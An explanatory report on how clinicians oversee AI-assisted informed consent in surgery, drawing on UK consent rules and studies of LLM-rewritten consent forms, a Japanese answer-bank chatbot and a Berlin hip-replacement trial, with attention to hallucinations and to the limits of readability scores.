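# Clinician oversight of AI-assisted informed consent in healthcare

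## What informed consent requires and where clinicians take part

Informed consent is a capable patient's voluntary agreement to care, given after the patient has received and understood the relevant information. Doctors need it before they operate, and getting it usually takes at least one conversation, a form and a signature. Hospitals and researchers now give parts of that work to AI consent tools, which write consent text, answer patients' questions or conduct part of the conversation. The treating clinician (the doctor or other professional who will carry out the procedure or is responsible for it) is still accountable for the result. How much that clinician should do in person, and when, is much less settled.

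### From diagnosis to operating theatre

In *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025) used an invented patient, Robin, in a survey about AI and surgery. Robin needs an operation to remove a diseased gallbladder through small cuts in the abdomen. The case is ordinary enough to show what consent involves for any patient.

The Royal College of Surgeons' *Consent* (2018), a guide to good practice for British surgeons, sets out ten steps from diagnosis to signature. The early steps concern the choice of treatment. Robin's surgeon explains the diagnosis and what will probably happen without treatment, then presents the options side by side, including no treatment. Robin gets time to read and think. They then discuss what Robin hopes to get from treatment, which options would achieve it, and what drawbacks those options have.

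A surgeon can't discuss everything that might go wrong, and the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, doesn't require it. Under the GMC's *Decision making and consent* (2020), doctors should usually cover the common side effects, any risk of serious harm however unlikely, and whatever this patient would consider significant for any reason. Lawyers call a risk material, meaning that it should be discussed, if a reasonable person in Robin's position, or Robin in particular, would consider it significant. Suppose Robin sings for a living. The breathing tube that anaesthetists use can leave a patient hoarse, usually for a few days and occasionally for longer. Most people wouldn't mind this much, but Robin might care about it more than about the scar, and the surgeon will only find out by asking.

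The surgeon should answer Robin's questions honestly, which sometimes means admitting uncertainty. But a doctor can't just ask whether the patient wants to know anything else, because patients don't know what they are missing. The Royal College of Surgeons attributes this point to the judges in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, the 2015 case that changed UK law on disclosure. The surgeon also has to check what Robin has understood. One method is teach-back, in which Robin explains the operation in Robin's own words and the surgeon corrects any mistakes.

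If Robin decides to go ahead, they sign the form at the end of that discussion and Robin takes a copy home. When Robin comes into hospital, the surgeon asks whether anything has changed. The GMC wants doctors to review the decision immediately before treatment, and considers this particularly important when a different doctor held the earlier discussion. Robin can withdraw at any time, even after signing the form. A patient awake under local anaesthetic can withdraw halfway through the procedure, but Robin will be asleep, so in practice the last chance is just before the anaesthetic.

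### The five conditions, and what paper can do

These stages are based on five conditions, which Allen and colleagues take from the literature on medical ethics and law. The patient must have the capacity to decide, have the relevant information, understand it, act voluntarily, and be able to communicate a decision.

A document can meet the last of these requirements, because Robin's signature communicates a decision. So does saying yes, which is all the GMC requires for most healthcare decisions. A document can also supply much of the information. A leaflet on gallbladder surgery may describe the operation and its common complications more fully than a hurried doctor would. But the leaflet won't cover singing unless somebody has found out that Robin sings, so the Royal College of Surgeons considers a preprinted list of a procedure's risks insufficient by itself.

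Checking that a patient understands requires a conversation, because Robin could tick a box next to "I have understood the above" without understanding it. Checking that consent is voluntary requires one too, since a partner sitting next to Robin may be pressuring Robin to sign. The GMC tells doctors who worry about such pressure to make sure they can talk to the patient alone.

UK doctors must presume that an adult has capacity, so most patients are never tested for it. A patient has capacity if they can take in, retain and weigh the information for a particular decision when it needs to be made, then communicate a choice. This ability can change with pain, fever or medication. The presumption is safe only if someone is in a position to notice when a patient lacks capacity.

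None of this shows that the exchange has to be with a doctor. Software can ask Robin to explain the operation back and point out mistakes in the answer, and researchers can measure whether it does this well enough. Allen and colleagues take AI-assisted consent seriously, but they assume that a human clinician will still assess capacity and voluntariness and be responsible for the consent as a whole.

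### Two conversations, and who holds the second

Surgical consent typically has two phases. In the first, as *Consent-GPT* (Allen, Earp and colleagues, 2023) describes it, the patient and the treating surgeon talk broadly about options and values, and the patient decides in principle to have the operation. The second phase, procedural consent, is a later conversation about the details and risks of the chosen procedure, and it ends with a signature. *Is there a standardised consent process within the surgical specialties?* (Hall, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) noted a growing consensus that consent should happen in stages.

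However, surgeons often delegate the second stage to junior doctors, who have medical degrees but are still training under senior colleagues. The treating clinician remains responsible for any part of the consent process they delegate. The GMC permits delegation if the delegate has suitable training, knows enough about the intervention and its alternatives, has the skill to hold a dialogue with the patient, and agrees to refer back when a matter is beyond their competence. The Royal College of Surgeons is stricter about treatment than about minor investigations such as a colonoscopy. It says that whoever discusses a treatment with the patient should be trained and qualified to provide it, and that the surgeon who holds the discussion should also sign the form.

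In practice, consent to procedures tends to be less thorough than this. According to Allen and colleagues (2023), a junior doctor typically assumes capacity, asks whether the patient is willing to proceed and has understood, and accepts the answers. The surgeon steps back in if there is reason for concern. So even without software, much of the consent process already rests on the assumption that a less expert delegate will spot difficult cases and refer them to a more senior colleague.

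### How ordinary consent goes

It's tempting to compare an AI tool with the careful surgeon of the official guidance. Robin may well meet somebody else.

In *Informed Consent Education in Obstetrics and Gynecology*, Propst, Tunitsky-Bitton and colleagues (2018) surveyed 281 trainees in that specialty. Nearly 90% had taken consent for a procedure without being sure of all its risks. Allen and colleagues, citing the same survey, describe these trainees as lacking sufficient knowledge of the relevant risks. That is harsher than the answers support, because the figure would include a trainee who knew every common complication but was unsure of one rare one, or who had taken consent while unsure only once. Still, about 92% had begun taking consent for operations in their first year after medical school, mostly learning by watching colleagues, and 62% wanted more training.

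Surveys elsewhere have found similar results. In a study of Irish surgical interns cited by Allen and colleagues, 57% had never had a formal explanation of the procedure from a senior colleague and 73% had never taken consent under supervision. In *Informed consent in gynecological oncology*, a German survey, 77% of assistant doctors reported informing patients about operations they had never seen. Teoh, Lee and colleagues (2023) surveyed doctors in training in Western Australia for *Perspectives on Current Attitudes, Enablers, and Barriers to Obtaining Surgical Informed Consent*, and 57% of the 380 who replied felt strongly comfortable and confident about obtaining surgical informed consent.

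Clinicians also often have little time to discuss consent. Allen and colleagues cite a survey of 550 UK surgeons in which 49% completed consent discussions in ten minutes or less, and other research in which doctors commonly sought consent on the morning of surgery or moments before it. Ten minutes might be enough for a patient who had a long talk in clinic a month earlier, but it probably isn't for one who first hears about the risks just before surgery.

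Replacing the junior doctor with a senior one might not fix this. *Patient consent in the post-Montgomery era* (2019), a study of several surgical specialties across Scotland, found that clinicians discussed benefits, risks and alternatives on the day of surgery in fewer than half of cases, though some of the other patients may have had the full discussion earlier. The rate was similar for clinicians of every grade but varied markedly between hospitals, which suggests that local routine matters more than seniority. Surgeons also disagree about which risks to mention, according to a systematic review that Allen and colleagues cite. Paper consent forms don't solve these problems, because they are often too complex and patients may not read them thoroughly, as Goldschmitt, Gleim and colleagues (2025) report from earlier research in *Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare*.

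Much of this evidence comes from voluntary surveys in which doctors described their own habits, and in Western Australia 77% of those surveyed did not respond. *Piloting a Nationwide Survey of General Surgery Residents* (2025) was prompted by a lack of nationwide, multi-centre data on how comfortable US trainees feel about taking consent. The exact percentages are therefore somewhat uncertain, but the general pattern is hard to doubt. AI should be compared with a short talk with a tired junior doctor at least as much as with the ideal consultation. Improving on that short talk may not be enough, however. If Robin's consent would have been invalid after ten minutes with the junior doctor, it could still be invalid with a tool that does slightly better.

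### What the software does

Many of the newer AI consent tools use a large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces written answers, such as the models behind ChatGPT. Given some text, an LLM calculates which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Developers first train it on enormous quantities of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Older chatbots mostly matched a question to a prewritten reply, but an LLM composes a new reply each time. It can therefore explain gallbladder surgery to Robin in simpler words, in Polish, or with the singing in mind, but no clinician can have read every answer in advance.

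A hallucination is a fluent statement by an LLM that is false or unsupported by its source. Robin might ask how often surgeons have to abandon the small cuts and open the abdomen, and get a precise percentage that no study found, stated as confidently as a correct one. This can happen because the model learned to produce likely text, which is not always true. Allen and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers may never eliminate the problem, and conclude that human oversight will always be necessary. Goldschmitt and colleagues also judged AI not yet suitable for use without medical oversight, but their search for studies ended in June 2024, so it covers much weaker models than today's. An LLM can also leave out the one risk that mattered to Robin, even if everything it says is true. Allen and colleagues note that failure to mention a complication is the most common reason for complaints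 about human-to-human consent.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives an LLM passages from chosen documents to base its answer on. A hospital might choose its own gallbladder leaflet and a national guideline. The software splits them into short passages and indexes them, often by converting each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. When Robin asks a question, the software finds the closest passages and gives them to the LLM with the question and an instruction to rely on them. This makes the LLM less likely to invent information and gives a reviewer something to check the answer against. The answer can still be wrong, because the search may fetch the wrong passage, the leaflet may be out of date or not cover the question, or the LLM may misstate the passages. A surgeon who has approved the leaflet has therefore not approved everything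 that Robin will read.

### Where a clinician can step in

A clinician can take part in AI-assisted consent in several ways, which differ in timing and in the kind of mistake they can catch.

- Approving content in advance. The clinician reads the consent text, or the documents behind a RAG system, before any patient does. One careful reading can serve hundreds of patients. It can catch a wrong figure or a missing risk, but nothing about how Robin in particular will take it.
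- Being present. The clinician sits with the patient while the tool explains or answers, and can interrupt. This catches the most and saves the least time.
- Consulting afterwards. The patient uses the tool first, perhaps at home, and then sees the clinician, who can ask what the patient made of it and put errors right before anyone signs.
- Reviewing a transcript. The clinician reads the conversation, or a summary of it, without necessarily speaking to the patient. Robin's question about hoarseness would show up there. Robin's partner leaning over the phone would not.
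- Being available on request. The patient or the tool calls the clinician in when needed. This is cheap, and it depends on somebody recognising the need, which is hard for patients who don't know what they are missing.

Hospitals can combine conversations with a doctor and with an LLM. *Empowering Patient Autonomy* (Allen, Levy and Wilkinson, 2025) proposes that the patient first talk to the doctor about goals and values, and then to an LLM for as long as the patient likes. The LLM writes a report on the patient's questions, concerns and apparent gaps in understanding. The doctor can then read the report and talk to the patient about anything still unclear before confirming consent. This is a sensible division of labour, but it relies heavily on the report. A doctor who reads only the report won't see a worry that the LLM left out.

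Any of the five can be clinician oversight or nominal sign-off. Clinician oversight is review or participation by a clinician who can detect a problem, correct it and stop the process. Nominal sign-off is recorded approval by a clinician who was unlikely to find or change anything. For example, Robin might tell the app twice about being frightened of losing work and get a general reassurance both times. One surgeon reads the transcript the week before the operation, notices this, rings Robin and is willing to postpone. Another opens the transcript between two other operations, when Robin is already in a gown, scrolls to the end and clicks "approved", which leaves the same entry in Robin's medical record as the first surgeon's review.

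## Consent text that clinicians approve in advance

Clinicians can step in earliest by reviewing the text before any patient sees it. An LLM drafts or rewrites a consent form, doctors and perhaps a lawyer read the draft, and the hospital gives everyone the approved version. The best-known project of this kind began with two trainee doctors in Rhode Island, Rohaid Ali and Fatima Mirza, according to *Lifespan*, OpenAI's own account of the project. They had used ChatGPT to prepare for their board exams and wondered whether it could also explain things to patients.

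### Fifteen forms and a one-sentence instruction

Many hospitals use one generic consent form for every operation. Ali, Connolly and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the literacy gap for surgical consents*, collected the generic forms of 15 large US academic medical centres, some from their own hospitals and the rest from hospital websites. The median form had 651 words. On 2 April 2023 they gave each form to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, with a one-sentence instruction to convert it to the average American reading level and keep the content and meaning the same.

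Three doctors then independently compared the old and new versions of all 15 forms, and each judged the content comparable in every form. A lawyer who defends doctors in malpractice cases made the same comparison and found every new version as legally sufficient as the old one. All four reviewers also co-wrote the paper, so they had some stake in the result.

The median readability grade fell from 13.9 to 8.9. This score estimates the US school grade a person needs to read a text, based on sentence and word length. The typical form went from the level of a college freshman to that of a pupil finishing eighth grade, roughly the reading level the researchers gave for the average American adult. The median form also shrank to 483 words, and the share of sentences in the passive voice fell from 38% to 20%.

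The Boston Globe's *Before and after* printed some of the sentences. One original read "My physician has discussed the use of procedural sedation." GPT-4 changed it to "My doctor talked to me about using this medicine", after a sentence explaining that the medicine makes the patient sleepy. The patient seems to lose nothing in the simpler version.

Other changes were less harmless. In one original, the patient agreed to additional procedures if the surgeon decided during the operation that they were "needed for reasons not known before the Procedure". In GPT-4's version, the patient agrees to them if "the Doctor thinks I need" them. Read literally, this also covers procedures the surgeon expected beforehand but never mentioned. GPT-4 also shortened a list of serious risks, so that "loss or loss of function" of a limb or organ became "loss of use". That phrase includes amputation, but a patient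 may think only of weakness. The reviewers still passed all 15 forms. They may have been right that none of this would matter in court, but "comparable" evidently allowed some changes in meaning.

Three weeks later the researchers gave GPT-4 the harder task of writing new forms for five operations, ranging from removing an inflamed appendix to placing electrodes in the brain of an awake patient with Parkinson's disease. The new forms had an average readability grade of 6.7. Three of the authors scored them on a 20-point checklist that other researchers had developed with input from patients, and all five got full marks. Specialist surgeons, who were again co-authors, read the forms and asked for no changes.

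### One form for 40,000 patients a year

Lifespan, Rhode Island's largest health system, applied the method to its own surgical consent form. GPT-4 wrote the first draft from almost the same instruction. The team then consulted doctors, risk managers and malpractice lawyers, according to *Talk to Me* (Lui, 2024) in Brown University's medical magazine. *Using ChatGPT to Facilitate Truly Informed Medical Consent* (Rethinking Clinical Trials, 2024), a summary of a talk by Mirza, reports that the form's readability grade fell from 12.6 to 6.7. According to OpenAI, the only change clinicians made came from the heads of anaesthesiology, who added "sleep medicine" next to "anesthesia".

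Lifespan began using the new form in September 2023. It was one page long, down from three, but GPT-4 had cut only a quarter of the words, so much of the reduction must have come from layout or later cuts. Every patient who has a procedure there gets this form, about 40,000 people a year. Lifespan later used the same process for chemotherapy consent forms and the forms patients fill in on arrival.

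The malpractice lawyers explained their support by telling Mirza's team that juries often read the consent form, and that a form people can understand may protect a doctor better. Hospitals often assume that legal wording protects them. Mirza was more cautious about chatbots that personalise consent for each patient. She thought the field wasn't ready for them because of hallucinations, and preferred central documents for now.

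A form is a sensible place to start because many patients read the same text. If 40,000 patients a year will read one page, a hospital can justify having several senior people spend an afternoon on it. But an error they miss reaches every patient until somebody notices it.

It's difficult to judge how good the review was, because a single correction might mean that the draft was excellent or that the reviewers read it lightly. But the reviewers did have the time and authority to change or reject the text, so the arrangement allowed for real clinician oversight.

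The benefit to patients is also uncertain. OpenAI describes patients' response as overwhelmingly positive, but this is based on what the doctors who ran the project heard from them. Ali and colleagues did not test their forms on patients. They also noted that many people never read the form, citing earlier studies that put the share who do between 1% and 45%.

### What later studies found

The 15-centre project used the spring 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Later researchers have mostly confirmed that LLMs write more readable consent forms than hospitals and professional societies do, but they agree less about the content.

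In *Quality of Conventional versus Artificial Intelligence Oral Surgery Consent Forms* (Gaessler, Remschmidt and colleagues, 2026), two oral surgery residents rated 136 forms from the web and 77 from four early chatbots. The chatbots' forms scored higher, with a median of 32.5 against 27.5 on a scale from 11 to 55, mainly because they more often discussed alternatives and explained why the dentist recommended the treatment. The web forms gave better instructions on what to do before and after surgery. The chatbots' forms were also easier to read, but their median reading level, grade 10.7, was still far above the sixth-grade level that experts recommend.

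*Large language models in patient education*, a review of the wider field, describes a study of eyelid surgery by Shiraishi and colleagues in which board-certified plastic surgeons rated ChatGPT's consent documents below the originals for accuracy, informativeness and accessibility. Goldschmitt and colleagues also noticed, across the studies they reviewed, that certified professionals were generally more critical of the AI's documents than people without medical training. This is probably partly because professionals see gaps that others miss and partly because they are attached to their own way of writing.

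Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, reviewed the research up to July 2026. Studies in plastic, oral and general surgery had reported shorter or more readable documents, but none had shown that patients understood more, decided better or were safer. The reviewers supported using LLMs to prepare consent material that clinicians then check. They also suggested a much stricter instruction than the single-sentence one from 2023, telling the model to use only the approved leaflet, keep every risk, alternative and number, and point out missing information instead of filling it in. They present this instruction as an unvalidated example and warn that no wording guarantees safety.

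### Seven liver forms from Korea

A South Korean study showed that a consent form can keep every risk on its list and still lose something important. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to rewrite seven hospitals' consent forms for liver resection, the surgical removal of part of the liver. Each new version had to suit a seventh-grade pupil and keep all essential information. The average sentence shrank from 15 words to 9, and the share of difficult words fell from 77% to 49%. Both Korean readability measures they used improved.

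Seven liver surgery specialists then rated the forms, at least two per form, without knowing which versions GPT-4o had edited. On a scale where 3 was the best mark, the average fell from 2.29 to 1.92 for the description of risks and from 2.21 to 1.71 for overall impression. Marks for benefits and alternatives hardly changed.

With only seven forms, the falls in average score were not statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.06 for risks and 0.13 for overall impression). Both were significant in a second analysis that allowed for strict and lenient raters and for differences between hospitals (p = 0.01 and 0.03). The evidence is therefore only suggestive, although six of the seven forms scored lower on risks.

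The researchers then looked at the form whose risk score had fallen furthest. GPT-4o kept the list of complications but often dropped how severe each one is, what it can lead to and how doctors treat it. The passages on liver failure and ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, lost such details. A patient could read that liver failure is possible without learning how bad it would be. This matters for consent because a complication's severity is much of what makes it a material risk.

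The specialists didn't report any outright omissions. They found the text too simple and not very professional, so it may have lost some marks for its tone, which a patient might not mind. No patient read either version, and patients might have taken in more from the thinner one.

The American reviewers probably found no such loss partly because they judged only whether two versions were comparable, yes or no, whereas the Korean specialists gave scores that could reflect a small loss. The American forms were also generic, so they had little detail about particular operations for GPT-4 to remove.

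### Seventy texts from Beijing

All these forms are the same for every patient. An LLM can also use the medical record to write a separate text for each patient, which the clinician can approve before the patient sees it. In *Quality, readability, and information fidelity*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 70 rheumatology patients at Beijing Tongren Hospital. All had received targeted therapies, which are drugs that act on specific molecules involved in a disease and can have serious side effects such as infections.

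For each patient, the researchers had the consent text that the doctor wrote at the time. They removed identifying details from the patient's record and gave the record to DeepSeek-V4-pro, a Chinese LLM released in 2026, which wrote a second text under the same headings. Three rheumatologists scored all 140 texts on 13 items without knowing who or what had written them.

The LLM's texts scored higher than the doctors', with a median total of 60 against 50. For the section on alternatives, the LLM's median score was 5 and the doctors' was 1. This is a serious failing in the doctors' texts, since patients can't really choose between alternatives they haven't been told about. The LLM also scored higher on risks and benefits. Its texts were slightly harder to read, though both kinds required at least a senior secondary school education.

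Two other doctors then checked every clinical statement against the patient's record, and a third settled disagreements. They found hallucinations in 19 of the LLM's 70 texts (27.1%) and in none of the doctors'. The rates of plain inaccuracy were similar, at 7 texts against 5. The doctors' texts left out relevant information more often, in 14 cases against 6, but this difference could be due to chance.

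Most of the hallucinations were plausible guesses about the patient, stated as facts. Suppose the record of Robin, the patient awaiting gallbladder surgery, mentions an inhaler. A text of this kind might state that Robin has asthma and discuss what that means for the anaesthetic. Robin would probably notice this error and object, but would be much less likely to notice a wrong inference from a blood test.

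The three rheumatologists who scored the texts had two hours of training in the scoring and access to the full records. One of their 13 items was fidelity to the source, for which both sets of texts got a median of 4. The LLM's average was very slightly lower, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The specialists' scores therefore barely reflected a problem that checking each statement against the record revealed in more than a quarter of the LLM's texts.

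Xie and colleagues conclude that LLMs are useful for drafting consent texts and checking them for completeness, but that a doctor must verify each draft item by item. This removes the main advantage of approving text in advance, which is that one review can serve many patients. At Lifespan, one careful review served 40,000 patients a year, whereas 70 individual texts need 70 careful reviews. The researchers did not measure how long such a review takes, and no patient saw the LLM's texts. Reviewing a draft might still be quicker than writing a good text from scratch, particularly for a doctor who would otherwise have left out the alternatives.

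### How scores rise while an error stays in

Readability grades are the easiest scores to explain, because anyone can compute them. The best known is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which Ali and colleagues used:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The Flesch-Kincaid grade depends only on sentence length and syllables per word. The instruction "Stop taking your blood thinner before the operation" has eight words and 14 syllables, which gives it a grade of 8.2. Changing "Stop" to "Keep" leaves the grade the same, but a patient who follows the new instruction may bleed dangerously during surgery. The formula also treats a rare short word as easy and a familiar long one as hard, so Ali and colleagues separately measured how rare the words were. They found that GPT-4 had replaced many rare words with common ones.

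A low grade doesn't guarantee that people understand the text, either. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 334 American adults one of three consent forms for the same drug study. The participants only imagined being patients, then answered 14 questions from memory.

| Form | Pages | Readability grade | Average share of correct answers |
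|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21 | 10.7 | 65.7% |
| Medium | 14 | 6.0 | 79.3% |
| Short | 3 | 5.3 | 69.3% |

The short form had the lowest reading grade level, but its readers did not do significantly better than readers of the original. Readers of the medium form did best. It kept much more of the information than the short form, but a professional firm had helped simplify its language, and it put the risks in tables and added timelines of clinic visits. The study covered consent to research and did not involve AI, but its results are a concern for a hospital that has just cut its form from three pages to one.

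Mirza's team found that across 798 federally funded clinical trials, each extra grade in the consent form's reading level was associated with a 16% higher dropout rate. This is some evidence in favour of easier forms, but the form may not be the cause, because complicated trials probably have both harder forms and more reasons to leave.

Quality checklists assess more than syllable counts, but most record only whether a topic is present. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Readability and Quality*, Ryu, Hwang and colleagues (2026) compared the American Society of Plastic Surgeons' forms for seven procedures with equivalent forms written by ChatGPT-3.5, a model older than GPT-4. ChatGPT's forms were 81% shorter, and their average reading grade was 10.5, compared with 13.6 for the society's forms. They averaged 74% for quality, compared with 65%, but with seven procedures the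 difference in quality could easily be due to chance.

One of the procedures was breast reconstruction with a tissue expander, a temporary implant that surgeons gradually fill to stretch the skin. Most expanders contain a magnet, and an MRI scanner's magnetic field could heat or move the expander. The society's form therefore warns patients not to have an MRI scan until a surgeon has removed it. The risk passage that Ryu and colleagues reproduce from ChatGPT's form has no such warning. The warning might appear elsewhere in the form, but the quality score would be the same either way. The checklist covers the procedure, the reasons for it, its benefits, the probability of its risks, and the alternatives. It awards a point if the form describes how likely at least one procedure-specific risk is.

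A total score can hide an error even when one of the items measures accuracy. In the Beijing study, the LLM's texts scored an average of 9.95 points higher than the doctors', and 9.38 of those points came from the sections on benefits, risks and alternatives. Only one of the 13 items measured fidelity. A text with an invented diagnosis could lose a point or two and still score well above a doctor's text that was accurate but less detailed.

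A high average score can hide an error that harms a patient. A form that covers every heading but is wrong about blood thinners is dangerous, however clearly it is written. A hospital that wants to approve text safely should therefore require every statement to be accurate, and use the scores only to choose between texts that meet that requirement.

### Approved answers, word for word

A chatbot can answer patients' questions, which a form can't, and clinicians can still approve its answers in advance if it doesn't write them itself. *A Locally Executable AI System for Improving Preoperative Patient Communication* (Sato, Nagata and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built in Japan for patients awaiting a tooth extraction or a gastroscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera down the throat to look at the stomach. The system is called LENOHA, an acronym that includes "No Hallucination".

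In a preprint under the same title, Sato, Matsushita and colleagues (2025) illustrate the danger with the example of a patient who asks whether they may drink water the night before a gastroscopy. If an LLM wrongly answers yes, the hospital may have to cancel the procedure, or the patient may come to harm.

1. Clinicians prepare a bank of common questions and approved answers in advance. It contains about 4,000 questions on tooth extraction and 1,600 on gastroscopy, many of them different ways of asking the same thing.
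2. When a patient types a message, a small language model converts it into a list of numbers, and the software compares this list with those of all the stored questions.
3. If the closest stored question is similar enough, the software classes the message as clinical and returns the approved answer word for word. "Similar enough" means a score of about 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match.
4. If no stored question reaches that score, the software classes the message as small talk. A different model, an LLM small enough to run on the clinic's own computer, then writes a reply.

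In the third step, the patient sees exactly what the clinicians approved, whereas with retrieval-augmented generation the LLM can still misstate the approved passages. Returning a stored answer also takes about a seventy-fifth of the energy needed to generate a reply, and no patient data leaves the building.

The fourth step is the weak one because it sends medical questions with no approved answer to the small-talk model, the only part of the system that can produce made-up answers. The researchers restricted that model's settings to discourage clinical advice. They also write that a clinical system ought to reject or defer questions it can't verify, and they list sending high-risk questions to clinicians among the preprint's aims. But the routing rule they tested can only give an approved answer or pass the question to the small-talk model. It doesn't refer questions to a clinician or tell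 the patient that the system can't help.

They tested the routing on 400 messages, half of them clinical questions and half small talk. The best version of the software got seven wrong. It mistook four pieces of small talk for clinical questions, including one about the doctor's holiday plans, which is harmless but a little odd for the patient. It also mistook three clinical questions for small talk: which medical conditions call for caution, whether to remove dentures, and what to do about numbness in the tongue or lips. Such numbness can be a sign of nerve damage after an extraction.

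Three mistakes in 200 clinical questions is a rate of 1.5%. General-purpose chatbots did better on this point when the researchers gave them the same sorting task in spring 2025. GPT-4o made six mistakes, all of the harmless kind, and Gemini made none.

The researchers could make the dangerous mistake rarer without changing the design much. They set the similarity threshold with the Youden index, a standard method that treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Missing a question about numbness is surely worse than giving an over-serious reply about the holidays, so a lower threshold would make sense, although more patients would then get an approved answer to a question they hadn't quite asked. Sato and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold or adding a second check for medical keywords. The simplest remedy would be to add a third response, which tells the patient that there is no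 approved answer and passes the question to a nurse or doctor.

Real patients' messages would probably be harder for the system to handle than the test messages, which other LLMs drafted in standard Japanese and specialists checked. The drafting instructions for the clinical questions used much the same list of topics as the question bank, so the test was a poor measure of how the system handles questions that the clinicians hadn't foreseen. The test also covered only the sorting. A question can be correctly classed as clinical and still bring up the wrong answer. For example, a patient who asks about drinking water on the morning itself could get the answer about the night before. The researchers gave the small-talk model 200 pieces of small talk and found nothing unsafe in its replies, but they did not report how it would have replied to the patient with numb lips.

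The researchers' definition also treats "I'm scared" as small talk, while a question about how to calm down counts as clinical. This is a reasonable rule for choosing a type of answer, but a frightened patient may be having second thoughts about the procedure, and a surgeon would not want them to get a friendly reply from a small LLM.

### Robin and the approved form

Advance approval works well for information that is the same for every patient. Suppose Robin's hospital has used an LLM to rewrite its leaflet on gallbladder surgery, and a surgeon, an anaesthetist and a lawyer have checked each statement against the old leaflet and the current guideline. Robin can then rely on its description of the operation, the usual complications and how common they are, and the alternatives, including no surgery. Robin also gets the same information however busy the staff are, which most junior doctors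 can't offer. If the software answers common questions with approved text, word for word, those answers are just as reliable and consistent.

None of those reviewers has met Robin, though. The leaflet probably lists hoarseness among the minor, temporary problems, which is appropriate for most readers but not for a singer.

The Beijing method partly fixes this, because the LLM writes from the patient's own record. But a medical record contains what clinicians thought worth writing down, which may not include the patient's job or fears. When the LLM went beyond the record, it often guessed, so somebody had to check every text.

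Approval also can't show whether Robin understood. A leaflet written at a sixth-grade level gives Robin a better chance, and the Emanuel trial suggests that good design can help further, but someone still has to check. In *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information*, a study of common cancer operations, the chatbots delivered a monologue and only once offered anything like a check on whether the user had followed it.

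Ali told The Boston Globe that consent would still need a conversation in which the doctor checks that the patient can explain the risks back. Ziya Gokaslan, who heads neurosurgery at Rhode Island Hospital, told Lui that AI doesn't take responsibility away from the doctor. So Lifespan's approved form was never meant to replace the surgeon's talk with the patient. Robin's surgeon can spend less of that talk reciting common complications and could use the time to ask what Robin does for a living.

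## Hip replacement consent in Berlin with a doctor present

After reading an approved form, patients can bring their own questions to the doctor. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, Donner, Knauer and colleagues (2025) describe how doctors at the Charité, Berlin's university hospital, sat in the room while ChatGPT answered such questions for 36 patients awaiting their first hip replacement.

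Few studies have put an LLM into a real consent consultation. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Hip and Knee Arthroplasty* (Garces, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies of generative AI in hip and knee replacement, most of which had people score the AI's output without using it in a clinic. The Berlin patients, by contrast, asked their own questions about an operation they were about to have.

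### How the consultation went

The consultations took place in German between May and July 2024, with GPT-4o, which was then OpenAI's newest model.

1. The patient read the consent form.
2. The doctor explained the operation and its risks, using the form as a guide, as German law requires a doctor to do orally. The patient had to save any questions.
3. The patient asked questions. In one group the doctor answered them. In the other two, the doctor typed each question into ChatGPT exactly as the patient had put it, then read the answer aloud word for word.
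4. In the two ChatGPT groups, the doctor corrected any wrong answers before the consultation ended.

The first 12 patients discussed consent with only a doctor. The next 12 had a doctor and plain ChatGPT, which was instructed to answer in German and in the style of a doctor. The last 12 had a doctor and a version of ChatGPT with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which drew on a long document about the operation and the hospital's care before and after it. Before each question, the doctor added an instruction to use only that document. The doctors didn't enter any information about the individual patient, so ChatGPT's answers were for a typical patient.

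| | Doctor only | Plain ChatGPT | ChatGPT with RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked by 12 patients | 20 | 39 | 52 |
| Average per patient | 1.7 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Average length of an answer | not reported | 283 words | 91 words |
| Answers with a hallucination | not assessed | 15 (38%) | 5 (10%) |
| Hallucinations rated "alarming" | not assessed | 1 | 2 |

The paper's abstract calls 20, 39 and 52 the mean number of questions, but they are totals for each group.

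### What the hospital's document fixed

Doctors graded all 91 of ChatGPT's answers, and the RAG version scored higher on every criterion, including accuracy (4.6 against 3.9 out of 5). Its hallucination rate was 10%, against 38% for the other version, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

However, some of that gap came from how the comparison was set up, because the graders judged accuracy partly by the Charité's own procedures, which plain ChatGPT had no access to. One answer included advice to sleep on the back with a pillow between the legs. Donner and colleagues counted this as a mild hallucination because modern, less invasive surgery has made the pillow unnecessary. Plain ChatGPT also gave the length of the hospital stay once as 3–7 days and another time as 5–10, while the RAG version kept to the document's 4–7 days. Errors like these concern local practice more than medicine,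 but they still matter to patients who will be staying at this hospital.

The document helped less with the worst errors. Two of the three alarming hallucinations came from the RAG version, about 4% of its answers, compared with 3% for plain ChatGPT. Three cases are too few to show which version was more dangerous, but there is no sign that RAG made serious errors rarer.

Four of the RAG version's five hallucinations came when the document had no answer to the question. ChatGPT was instructed to use only the document but answered anyway. The Japanese system that Sato and colleagues built has a similar weakness, but in Berlin a doctor was present and could have answered if ChatGPT had passed the question on. The researchers later used the errors to improve the document, which helps patients who ask the same questions but not those who ask others that nobody foresaw.

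Nobody graded the doctors' own answers to the 20 questions in the first group, although the researchers had a record of them. The study therefore can't show whether an error in 10% of answers is worse than what patients normally get. A doctor might well have made fewer errors about hip replacement.

Models have also improved since 2024. Voss, Jaeger and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating ChatGPT-5's Performance in Answering Common Patient Questions*, found no false or unsafe statement in 25 answers about keyhole hip surgery. But ChatGPT-5 also wrote the questions, and real patients ask more unusual ones, such as the Berlin patient who wanted to know which type of artificial hip squeaks.

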